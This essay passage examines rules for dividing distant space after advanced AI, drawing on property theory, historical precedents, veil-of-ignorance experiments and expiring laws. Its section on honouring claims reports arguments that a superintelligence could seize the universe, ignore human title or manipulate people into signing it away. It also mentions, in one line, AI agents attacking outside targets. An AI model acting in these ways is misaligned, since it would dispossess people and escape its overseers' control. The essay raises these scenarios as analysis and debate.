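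Nobody owns a position in geostationary orbit, yet operators have launched hundreds of satellites there because the ITU's rules protect them from interference while they use it. They needed that protection more than ownership, so the claim that people leave a resource unused unless someone owns it does not fit this orbit. Friedman has a point, though, that an operator who owned its position would have a reason to clear away a dead satellite and sell the space.

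Ownership has not been enough to start an industry either. By early 2019, other firms had bought Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, two American companies that Luxembourg had courted with its law, and neither had mined anything. Cost was the main obstacle, as Frosch had told the Senate in 1980.

Space law could also reward investors without giving them land permanently. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* proposes that people compete for temporary rights to plots on the Moon. They would keep their profits and pay rent into a fund that helps others compete for plots later. A company would still have a reason to go early, but arriving early would not decide who holds the plot a century later.

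## What would each rule for dividing distant space produce?

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but nobody has had to apply it beyond the solar system. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light-years away, and Voyager 1 would take more than 70,000 years to travel that far. People have started to discuss who should get distant space because advanced AI might speed up engineering enough to make such journeys practical within decades. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that probes could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, each with perhaps 100 billion stars.

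Governments may divide up territory before they know much about it. Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had signed a treaty dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the new land, and Columbus thought it was Asia. *Carving up the future* warns that governments and AI companies might settle the long-term future in a similar hurry. Negotiators who are short of time borrow from whatever documents already exist, so the essay urges people to start drafting principles now. Such documents do reach powerful people, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project.

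The Spanish and Portuguese treaty didn't bind anyone who hadn't agreed to it. England and France colonised land on the Spanish side of the line, and the Dutch seized part of Brazil on the Portuguese side. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But according to the same essay, delay has its own risk, because the first country to take the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one.

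### Who may take an unowned galaxy?

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke gave the classic account of how an unowned thing can become property. He thought the earth originally belonged to everyone in common, but each person owned his own labour. Someone who gathers acorns mixes his labour with them, and so makes them his. Locke added that the gatherer must leave "enough, and as good" for others and must not take more than he can use before it spoils.

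Nozick asked how much a person can claim by working on part of it. If an astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars, does he own the patch, the planet, or the whole uninhabited universe? If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I surely lose the juice without coming to own the sea. A probe that builds a factory on one moon would raise the same question about the other 100 billion stars in its galaxy.

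Nozick also noticed that Locke's first limit could rule out all private property. If the last person to arrive finds no land left, the person who took the last plot broke the rule. But then the person before him also left too little, and so on back to the first. Nozick therefore weakened the limit. In his version, now called the Lockean proviso, a person may take an unowned thing if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. For example, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes.

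A claim to a distant galaxy easily passes Nozick's test. A farmer in Ghana can't use a galaxy a billion light-years away, so she loses nothing she could have used if a company takes it, or even if it takes all 20 billion. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this baseline is arbitrary, because it compares people's positions only with a world in which nobody owns the thing. Compared with a world in which everyone got an equal share, the farmer would lose two and a half galaxies.

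Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner, Peter Vallentyne and Michael Otsuka agree with Nozick that people own themselves and what they earn. But they argue that nobody made the stars, so nobody starts with a better claim to them than anyone else. In Steiner's version, a person may take more than an equal share but owes the others compensation for the excess.

How much a settler would owe depends on how much of a galaxy's value comes from nature. Locke thought that labour created 90% or even 99% of the value of useful things. If the higher figure holds for galaxies, equal shares in the raw material are worth only a hundredth of what the settlers eventually have. But if AI does nearly all the work cheaply, energy and matter will be the scarce resources, and most of the value will come from nature.

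Nozick's theory supports first possession, and left-libertarianism supports equal claims. Neither justifies dividing space according to present wealth. Locke's labour theory falls between them, because its requirement to leave enough for others is hard to reconcile with one settler taking everything.

### First come, first served

Under first possession, whoever reaches a star first owns it. The rule rewards an early start for nearby stars and speed for distant galaxies. A probe that flies at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in a little over 40 years, so a rival that leaves a century later cannot beat it. But if the first probe heads for a galaxy a billion light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a rival that leaves 100 years later at 99.00001 per cent will get there first (ignoring the expansion of the universe).

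A first-come rule would give settlers an incentive to burn fuel. Over a billion light years, a probe at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about nine million years before one at 99 per cent, but would need 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. Rivals would have the same reason to go faster still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that settlers might burn through whole stars to speed up their probes, and that the race would favour "locust" value systems, which care only about acquiring more. Forethought is unsure how much would be wasted, because nobody knows whether anyone could harvest a star's energy that fast.

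Under first possession, the gains would go to whoever had the largest industry in space, and early settlers of nearby stars could use those stars as fuel in the race for more distant ones. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on starting shares, though a company's skill in building probes would matter too.

### One dollar, 4.4 million stars

Dividing space by present wealth would avoid the race. Lovre's *If the stars were given out today* starts from a UBS estimate that the world's wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022 and calculates that each dollar would bring its owner about 4.4 million stars.

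| Wealth | Share of people | Share of the stars | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | about 3 billion stars |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | about 74 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | about 600 billion |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | about 8 trillion |

If people can reach distant galaxies, each person in the poorest group would still get 3 billion stars. If people can settle only the Milky Way, a star costs about $4,500. The poorest group then gets one star for every six people, while Elon Musk, with the $432 billion he had at the end of 2024, gets about 100 million. In either case, the average millionaire gets about 2,500 times as much as someone in the poorest group.

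Something like this could happen without anyone passing a law. If a government sold galaxies for ordinary money tomorrow, only people who already have money could bid. Announcing the rule in advance would make things worse, as it would for permits to run AI chips. Every extra $1,000 that someone held on the chosen date would get them another 4.4 billion stars, so people would make risky bets beforehand, and investors in AI companies would have a reason to oppose any slowdown that might delay their returns.

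### Two and a half galaxies each

Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person 2.5. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed this kind of division in 1986. On a date he called "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal, permanent and saleable share of whatever in the universe had no owner. The division would happen only once, so people would provide for their descendants out of their own shares. This would reward thrift and give nobody a reason to have more children to get more galaxies.

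In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive the idea as an answer to AGI. They expect machines to outdo people at nearly every job, so that human skills will earn little or nothing. They also expect an extraordinarily fast-growing economy to bring very high returns to owners of capital, of which most people have little. Owners would resist if governments redistributed their property, but unclaimed space has no owners, so Peterson and colleagues suggest that distributing saleable rights to it may be the "least-disruptive approach". Like David Friedman, they object to homesteading because the race for title is wasteful. They would rely on later trade to put each resource to good use, as Coase's theorem predicts.

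Their plan is less disruptive than a wealth tax, but a country with the only working probes would have to give up a strong fallback, since it could otherwise take distant stars without asking. Galaxies are also a problem as a source of income, because people can use a claim to a place that a probe will reach in a million years to pay this year's rent only if somebody buys it. The more urgently people need the money, the sooner they will sell and end the equal division.

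The epilogue to *AI 2040* and its supplement on space reach a similar arrangement in a different way. After superintelligence arrives, people receive claims to space that they can sell. The epilogue acknowledges that wealthy people would control much of space because others would trade their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses how to enforce property rights. One of its suggestions, which Forethought develops, is to put a superintelligent guard on every probe to stop settlers from seizing other people's stars.

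This part of the plan is easy to miss. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team took it out of the main scenario because they worried that discussing what type of auction to use for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. But they published the epilogue and supplement alongside the scenario, and the blog told its readers where to find them, so the team played this part down but did not hide it.

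### Could the rich buy everyone out?

The main objection to saleable claims is that they would turn the wealth people happened to have before AGI into permanent shares of the universe. Ordinary inequality matters less as people get richer, since a second mansion adds little to the first. But if people could live as minds running on computers, each extra year of life would take additional energy, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

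UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the rich could afford to buy up most people's claims. The commenter argues that giving everyone a claim would flood the market with capital, and there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Even people without a strong interest in their part of the universe presumably care about it somewhat, and some would keep it for stranger reasons, such as wanting to be worshipped by the life they create there.

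Whether this is right depends on the price of a claim. If everyone wanted $50,000 for theirs, buying every claim would cost $400 trillion, nearly all the world's wealth. But the 39.5 per cent of people with less than $10,000 have about $700 on average. If each accepted $1,000, buyers could get these people's eight billion galaxies for $3.2 trillion, or 1.5 per cent of what the world's millionaires own.

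Competition between buyers would raise the price only to what they were willing to spend on something so distant. Buyers would also worry that a later government would cancel such lopsided sales, which would keep the price down.

The timing of the claims therefore matters. In *AI 2040*, according to Astral Codex Ten, governments pay everyone a dividend that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Someone with that income has no reason to sell two and a half galaxies for $1,000, so UmamiCuboid's argument is much stronger if the dividend comes before the claims than if the claims are meant to replace it. Even then, the rich might be far richer than they are today and could offer far more for each galaxy.

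### What happened to Russia's vouchers

Critics of saleable claims often compare them to the privatisation of Russian industry. From October 1992, the government gave nearly every Russian a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. Many sold cheaply, and within a decade a small group of businessmen controlled much of the economy. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated in 2005 that 22 of them controlled about 40 per cent of the industry in their survey.

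The economic literature only partly supports the comparison. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who helped design the programme, defended saleable vouchers in *Privatizing Russia* (1995), arguing that poor people should be able to get cash at once and that investors needed large stakes to discipline bad managers. But much of the concentration of ownership had other causes. The rules let workers and managers buy a majority of their own company on easy terms, and most companies chose that option. By 1994 these insiders owned about two-thirds of the average privatised company.

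In a 2000 study of Russian privatization, Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova blamed managers and controlling owners who looted companies while the courts failed to protect small shareholders. In 1995 the government also began handing stakes in oil and metal companies to a few bankers through rigged auctions that did not use vouchers.

A ban on selling vouchers would not have saved Russians from losing out, because they would have kept shares in companies that managers were stripping of assets. An equal claim to a galaxy could lose its value in the same way if a company promised to settle the galaxy and then kept the proceeds. Peterson and colleagues prefer the Polish version, in which 27 million people received certificates in professionally managed funds. That protects people from choosing bad companies, but it gives fund managers more power, and Poles could sell their certificates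 too.

### Claims that nobody can sell

A government could give everyone 2.5 galaxies and ban all sales. Governments already ban people from selling themselves into slavery, and most countries ban the sale of kidneys. A ban on selling galaxies would also have to cover loans secured on a claim and thousand-year leases, since these can transfer nearly everything except the title.

The 1971 settlement of land claims by Alaska's native peoples is a precedent. The US Congress gave 44 million acres and almost a billion dollars to new corporations owned by those peoples. Each eligible person enrolled in one of these corporations received 100 shares, which nobody could sell for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, many people feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. In 1987 Congress extended the ban for as long as a corporation's shareholders want to keep it, and they have kept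 it. But people born after the 1971 law passed had no automatic right to shares, and only some corporations have since voted to include them.

The ban keeps ownership equal, but the benefits could still become unequal. Nobody can settle a galaxy alone, so each owner would need a company with probes. Suppose a settled galaxy is worth 100 and there are only a few companies, each able to settle a small fraction of the galaxies people offer them. A company that dislikes one owner's terms can turn to the next, while the owner may have no other offer. In the bargaining formula that gave the baker her wage, the company's fallback is then close to 100 and the owner's is close to zero. The companies could end up with most of the value without owning any galaxies. A union, like those proposed for data workers, would get the owners a better deal.

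UmamiCuboid also worries about equal claims, whether or not people may sell them, because many people are religious or secular fanatics and AI might help them keep their views forever. The epilogue sets some limits, such as bans on slavery and torture, but UmamiCuboid thinks these are nowhere near enough. A rule that gave less to people with the wrong beliefs would not be neutral in aim, and someone would have to decide whose beliefs were wrong. Stricter limits on what anyone may do with a galaxy would at least apply to everyone.

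### Giving it out slowly

The space supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. Because nobody has experience managing a galaxy, Peterson and colleagues would likewise hold most of each person's share in trust, as rich parents do for young children.

Galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but waiting loses few of them. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, which is four galaxies out of 20 billion, or about 400 over a century. Peterson and colleagues quote a figure of 50 galaxies a second from the investor Jaan Tallinn, but this can't be right for the galaxies within reach, because at that rate all 20 billion would be gone in 13 years.

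In return for those 400 galaxies, people could correct mistakes between rounds and include those born later. But the holders of the first tenth might use it to grow so strong that nobody could make them share the rest. Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project has the same weakness.

A trust that ends on a fixed date may also only postpone the sales. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided Native American reservations into family plots, which the US government was to hold in trust for 25 years. Indian land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss came from "surplus" land that the government sold to settlers, but families also lost millions of acres after the trusts ended, often because they were poor or could not pay the taxes, problems that the trust period had not solved.

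*AI 2040* also suggests reserving 10 per cent of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. If a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies. That would strongly encourage cooperation during a dangerous period, but it would also tempt people to bribe the judges or to do good deeds where the judges could see them.

### Shares for governments

Governments might prefer to divide space among themselves. If each received a share in proportion to its population, China would get about 3.5 billion galaxies, the United States 850 million, and Luxembourg about 1.7 million. Each country's people would hold the same total under equal individual claims, but here the government would decide how to use the galaxies.

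The most serious objection to dividing galaxies by population is that it could give dictators permanent power over vast numbers of future people, under a treaty that the democracies had promised to respect. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates governments, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. At that share, autocratic governments would receive more than 14 billion of the 20 billion galaxies. Future rulers could be better or worse than present ones, but people living under a bad one might have nowhere to go.

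Individual claims would not fully solve this problem, because a government that can confiscate a farmer's land can also confiscate his claim to galaxies. They would help only if he could leave and take his claim with him. The right to leave is weak for the same reason in a Hutterite colony, where departing members cannot take a share of the property.

Population shares would also be hard to negotiate. The United States has 4 per cent of the world's people and a far larger share of its rockets and AI chips, so on Krasner's argument it would reject them. The two superpowers might instead split space between themselves, as Spain and Portugal did with lands outside Europe. This would be easier to agree on but would leave out most of the world.

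Earlier, four questions helped to compare rules that all favour somebody. The table applies them to the five ways of dividing space.

| Rule | Would its backers keep it if they changed places with the losers? | Range of outcomes | Dependence on starting shares | Can the losers reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | Unlikely | Wide at first, then whatever the fastest settlers want | Very high | Hardly, once others have settled |
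| Present wealth | Unlikely | Narrow, since few people own most of it | Total | Only by taking property |
| Equal, saleable | Probably, on the day of issue | Very wide | Low at first, higher with each sale | Not after they have sold |
| Equal, unsaleable | Probably | Wide, but large projects need many owners | Low for ownership, higher for profits | Yes, by changing the law |
| States by population | Large states would not | At most about 200 governments' plans | High, through borders and population | Only where citizens can change their government |

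Nobody has yet adopted any of these rules, so the answers about changing places are guesses, and there are no makers whose intentions we could examine. We can still predict the rules' unequal effects with some confidence. Equal claims do best overall. Banning sales makes them more equal but prevents trades that both sides may want. Releasing the space in stages improves all five rules, because people can reconsider a rule while some of the space is still undivided.

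### Would anyone honour the claims?

Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* calls the whole discussion a failure of imagination. Some prominent writers on AI expect that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies. Lermen answers that property rests on the power to enforce it, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any state. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, and the Spanish took it. An AI that wanted the universe for itself would have no more reason to respect a human title deed than we have to respect a dog's claim to the trees it marks. Many such AIs might respect one another's property but not ours. Even an AI that followed the letter of the law could talk people into signing everything away.

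Lermen adds that an AI that truly cared about humanity would not preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built. This is a stronger argument against dividing space by present wealth than against property, since such an AI might well give everyone an equal share.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agreed in reply that nobody gets anything if the AI is hostile. He also agreed that property might not survive even if it isn't, but he thinks it could. Companies currently train their models to follow a written specification that requires them to serve users, obey the law and defer to the company in certain ways. If that method keeps working, a superintelligence might behave like a very good employee. Anyone who wanted it to serve one person's ambitions would have to get the change past safety researchers, shareholders and the government. The new economy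 would then grow out of the old one, and money might keep its value, partly because rich people run the companies and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system.

Lermen doubts the method will keep working. He says the specification is for chatbots, and that training a model to follow it in conversations does not motivate the model to follow it when it could take over. Another commenter asked whether a whole company, not just its chief executive, might use the AI against everyone else. Alexander's reply addresses the danger from a single ambitious executive better than the danger from a whole company.

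The two disagree mostly about how likely AI is to remain obedient, and there is no way to settle that yet. But if property survives because nobody has time to change it, as in Alexander's scenario, people would keep the shares they already held, without anyone having argued that this is fair. Any equal division would need an agreement made in advance.

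## Can the choice of rules be made fair?

Negotiators trying to divide distant space equally would each want the version of equality that suited them best. Hayek's mothers could agree on the order in which a doctor would see their children because none of them knew whose child it would help. Other writers have tried to recreate that ignorance, or to make up for its absence by giving everyone the same budget or letting rules expire. All of these methods are fairer than plain bargaining, but each requires someone to make another choice first.

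### Choosing before you know your place

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, considered how many people's agreement a self-interested member would want a group to need before it could act. Suppose a village of 100 households votes on roads that everyone pays for. If 51 households can order a road, one villager expects to lose 40 a year on roads she doesn't want and 10 in time spent at meetings. If 70 must agree, those losses are 20 and 15. If 95 must agree, they are 2 and 90, because a few households can hold out for favours. Her total loss is lowest, at 35, when 70 must agree. Her neighbours should reach a similar answer, since none of them can predict which side of each future vote they will be on.

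Buchanan and Tullock thought a villager choosing the voting rules would want something close to unanimity before the village could change anyone's property rights, because a bad decision could ruin her. But this assumes that the village has already settled who owns what. Villagers are uncertain about future votes but know what they own now, so a villager with no property would prefer a lower threshold, since she has little to fear from such changes and might gain from them.

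The two economists admitted that their theory has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups, one of which has a clear advantage at the start. They also saw that people need a rule for choosing the rule, and another for choosing that one, but they set this problem aside by assuming that everyone must agree at the first stage. Requiring unanimity protects everyone, but it gives the most protection to people with a good fallback, because they lose little by refusing.

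Buchanan's standard example of real uncertainty was liability for accidents, according to Bet On It's *Magna Carta Club*. Drivers know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause the next crash or be hurt in it. The economist Bryan Caplan conceded on Econlib (2010) that some constitutional rules may involve similar uncertainty, but argued that most are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". At least one part of the American constitution fits his argument. The delegates of 1787 knew which states had many slaves, and southern delegates secured a clause that counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress.

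Lawmakers can sometimes deliberately create uncertainty about who will gain or lose from a decision. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) describes rules that do this to restrain decision-makers' self-interest. For example, the Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, so members who vote for a rise can't be certain of receiving it.

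### Groups of five behind a veil

Rawls went further and imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that they don't know their own status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or temperament. Rawls argued that they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would maximise average well-being. Philosophers still disagree, and *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* defends Rawls's answer against a recent argument that nobody behind the veil would choose it.

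Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people in roughly this position would agree unanimously, and whether they would choose the difference principle. The fullest account is in Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, which covers 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The researchers taught each group of five about four principles, using sets of household incomes like these:

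| Richest household | Poorest household | Average of five income classes | Principle that selects this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
| $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | Highest floor, as Rawls proposed |

The group then discussed the principles for as long as it liked. Members could propose other principles, and had to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. In the basic version, the experimenters used the chosen principle to pick a set of payments and assigned each person a place in it at random. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a set at random.

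Rawls was right that people would agree. All 76 groups that needed unanimity and had no time limit reached it. The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had told groups to vote after five minutes. But only one of the 81 groups that made a choice picked the highest income floor, as Rawls expected people to do, and ten picked the highest average income. About three in four chose the highest average with a floor, so that nobody would be destitute and people could still get rich.

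The veil led most groups to the same kind of rule, but they agreed less about how high the floor should be. It averaged about $10,300 in Manitoba, $11,300 in Florida and $19,700 in Warsaw. The stakes were also a few dollars, not a lifetime's income, and the students knew who they were; one mentioned that he planned to make "a hell of a lot of money".

### An AI assistant and two principles

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really computer programs. Some players had fields with many trees and others had few. The participant had to tell the assistant either to help the worst-off players or to maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields.

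People who chose before learning which field they had were more likely to help the worst-off. In the two largest studies the odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2, so if half the players who knew their field helped the worst-off, about 70 per cent of those who didn't know would. Players who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were much more likely to do so, while attitude to risk predicted little, so those who helped were probably not just avoiding risk.

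The researchers then gave each player a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66 per cent of players who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil stuck with it even though it would now put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their place. But this last round was hypothetical, so players lost nothing by sticking with their choice.

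The way the researchers presented the options also mattered. The veil had no significant effect when they called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts, although that study was small. With only two options, nobody could choose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students favoured. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixtures. Even when people don't know their own places, somebody still has to choose which options they are offered, and McKelvey's work on voting shows how much influence that gives.

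### Is anyone in an AI deal that uncertain?

The parties to a deal on computing power or training data know roughly what they would get under each rule, so the theory of uncertainty does not apply to them directly. The theory is more promising for accidents, because no company can be sure whose agents will be the next to attack outside targets, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. AI developers could therefore agree on liability and incident reporting for much the same reasons as Buchanan's drivers, though a company that knows it is careless would be less willing.

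Rivals may also be uncertain who will win a race. *How to make the future better* argues that the United States should be willing to share power with China, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. Suppose a country's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so each additional slice adds less than the one before. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning everything would then accept any certain share above 64 per cent, and its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would accept anything above 4 per cent. If the leader's chance were 99 per cent, it would want at least 98 per cent.

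So uncertainty can lead countries to agree on unequal terms, because each country's share depends on its chance of winning. A third country with no chance of winning the race has nothing to bargain with. Delaying the treaty's start, an approach that works for congressional pay, would help only if the lead were likely to change hands in the meantime. A leader that expected its advantage to grow would be no more uncertain about its future position than before.

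### A hundred tokens each

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who know who they are and bid for everything on an uninhabited island, each with the same number of clamshells. The result is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

Suppose A and B each have 100 tokens to bid on two groups of stars, one near and one far. A values the near group at 80 and the far group at 20, while B values each at 50. A bids everything on the near group and B bids everything on the far group, so each group sells for 100 tokens. Neither envies the other, because A values B's stars at only 20 and B values both groups equally.

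If A instead starts with 180 tokens and B with 20, the near stars sell for 160 and the far ones for 40. A buys all the near stars and half the far ones, and B gets the other half. B values its own share at 25 and A's at 75. Both auctions followed the same rules, but the second fails the envy test because the tokens were split unequally.

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). Every user would get the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for a shared pool of computing power, private datasets and priority in the queue for running tasks. Prices would rise for whatever users wanted most, and users would get more of the currency from time to time so that the allocation could follow changes in what they want.

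Tomašev and colleagues recognise that better agents would bid better. If one person's agent pays 10 per cent less than other agents for everything, its 100 tokens buy what would cost the others about 111. People who have no agent, or don't want one, are left out. The currency would also need limits on exchange with ordinary money, or rich users could buy more of it.

Equal tokens divide only what is in the pool. If the pool holds 5 per cent of the world's chips, the other 95 per cent stay with their owners however fair the auction is. Dworkin could put the whole island up for sale because nobody lived there. Distant space is also uninhabited and could be auctioned in the same way, but Google already owns its data centres.

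### Rules that expire

Another way to deal with an unfair choice is to make it temporary. *How to make the future better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, particularly on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead by then. Madison objected that government would be unstable and property would lose value as each deadline approached.

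The essay's reason for urgency is that AI could make early arrangements last much longer than they used to. Laws and regimes have usually ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, or new technology upset the balance of power. The essay collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people with advanced AI would have greater control over the future and face less disruption. A regime that lasted a few decades might develop the means to last for centuries. This is a forecast, and past rulers have been wrong about how long their arrangements would survive.

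MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. If computing power doubled every year, a law set to expire after 20 years of computation at the initial rate would expire in its fifth year. This would help the law's expiry keep pace with fast change, but a country with most of the world's chips could bring the deadline forward by running more of them.

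The historical evidence on whether expiry clauses work is mixed. Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a 20-year charter, which lapsed in 1811 when the vice president broke a tie in the Senate against renewing it. The second bank's 20-year charter also lapsed. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed. But Congress attached an expiry date to 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. These are a few well-known American cases, so they don't show how often such clauses succeed.

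A law's opponents normally need a majority to end it, but if the law has an expiry clause, its supporters need a majority to keep it. Whether this helps the weaker side depends on which rule expires. Intelsat's interim agreements gave the United States a majority of votes, so their temporary status helped its partners. A cap on computing power would restrict the country with the most chips, so its expiry would free that country to build as many as it liked. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, which left both governments legally free to deploy more. Negotiators therefore need to decide in advance what will happen if nobody agrees on a renewal, because that will be each side's fallback.

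### Who counts?

All of these remedies require a decision about who takes part. Rawls first put the members of a single society behind his veil. The political theorist Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that the veil should cover everyone in the world, which would make the difference principle global. Rawls disagreed, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he placed representatives of whole peoples behind a second veil. He thought they would agree to help struggling societies, but not to keep improving the position of the world's poorest. Although the two methods are similar, the choice of participants greatly changes what a farmer in Ghana would be owed.

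Future people pose the same problem. If the division of space also counts 72 billion people not yet born, each person's share falls from two and a half galaxies to a quarter of one. Jefferson's answer was that the earth belongs to the living, but this is a moral view that needs defending.

The hardest case is a digital mind that can copy itself. Suppose A makes eight copies of itself before the auction. If every mind gets 100 tokens, A and its copies have 900 and B has 100, the same ratio as 180 to 20. A and its copies win all the near stars and half the far ones. This time the result passes the envy test, because B values its half of the far stars at 25 and any one copy's bundle at only about 8. Whether this is equal treatment or cheating by A depends on whether the copies are people or tools.

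The rules could instead require A to share its original 100 tokens with its copies, as Drexler wanted people to provide for their descendants out of their own shares. Copying would then give A no advantage, but each of the nine minds would have about 11 tokens, while B would have 100. If the tokens went to the company that owned the copies, the arrangement would resemble the three-fifths clause, which counted enslaved people to give their owners more power.

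Software can multiply as fast as there are chips to run it, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity. Commercial convenience might determine what rights AIs get before this problem is solved. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* predicts that AIs will get some rights soon because it is useful for them to sign contracts, as corporations do, and notes that the first legal decisions could set a precedent.

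### How far back the problem goes

People would need a procedure to decide who counts, but they would first have to decide who takes part in that procedure, and so on. Every method of choosing rules leads to this regress, so no one can show that a method's result is fair without some moral judgement from outside the method.

The remedies are still useful despite the regress. An auction with equal budgets replaces an argument about every star with an argument about who may bid, what is for sale and when. There are fewer of these questions, and people can see how much each answer matters by trying the others. Ghana's share of distant space would depend on whether we counted living people, future generations or states, but it would get something in each case, and probably nothing under first possession. People can accept a conclusion that holds under every serious answer without first resolving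 the regress.

The remedies fail when the main dispute is about who counts, as it was in Senator Douglas's plan to let settlers vote on slavery. Rules for digital minds may have the same problem, and an expiry clause might not correct a mistake. If copies got votes and came to outnumber everyone else, they would decide whether to renew the rule, whereas if they got none, the people who benefited from excluding them would decide. Limits on copying and a way for the excluded to argue their case would have to be in place before any equal vote or budget. Releasing resources in stages would at least leave some for the excluded if they turned out to be right.
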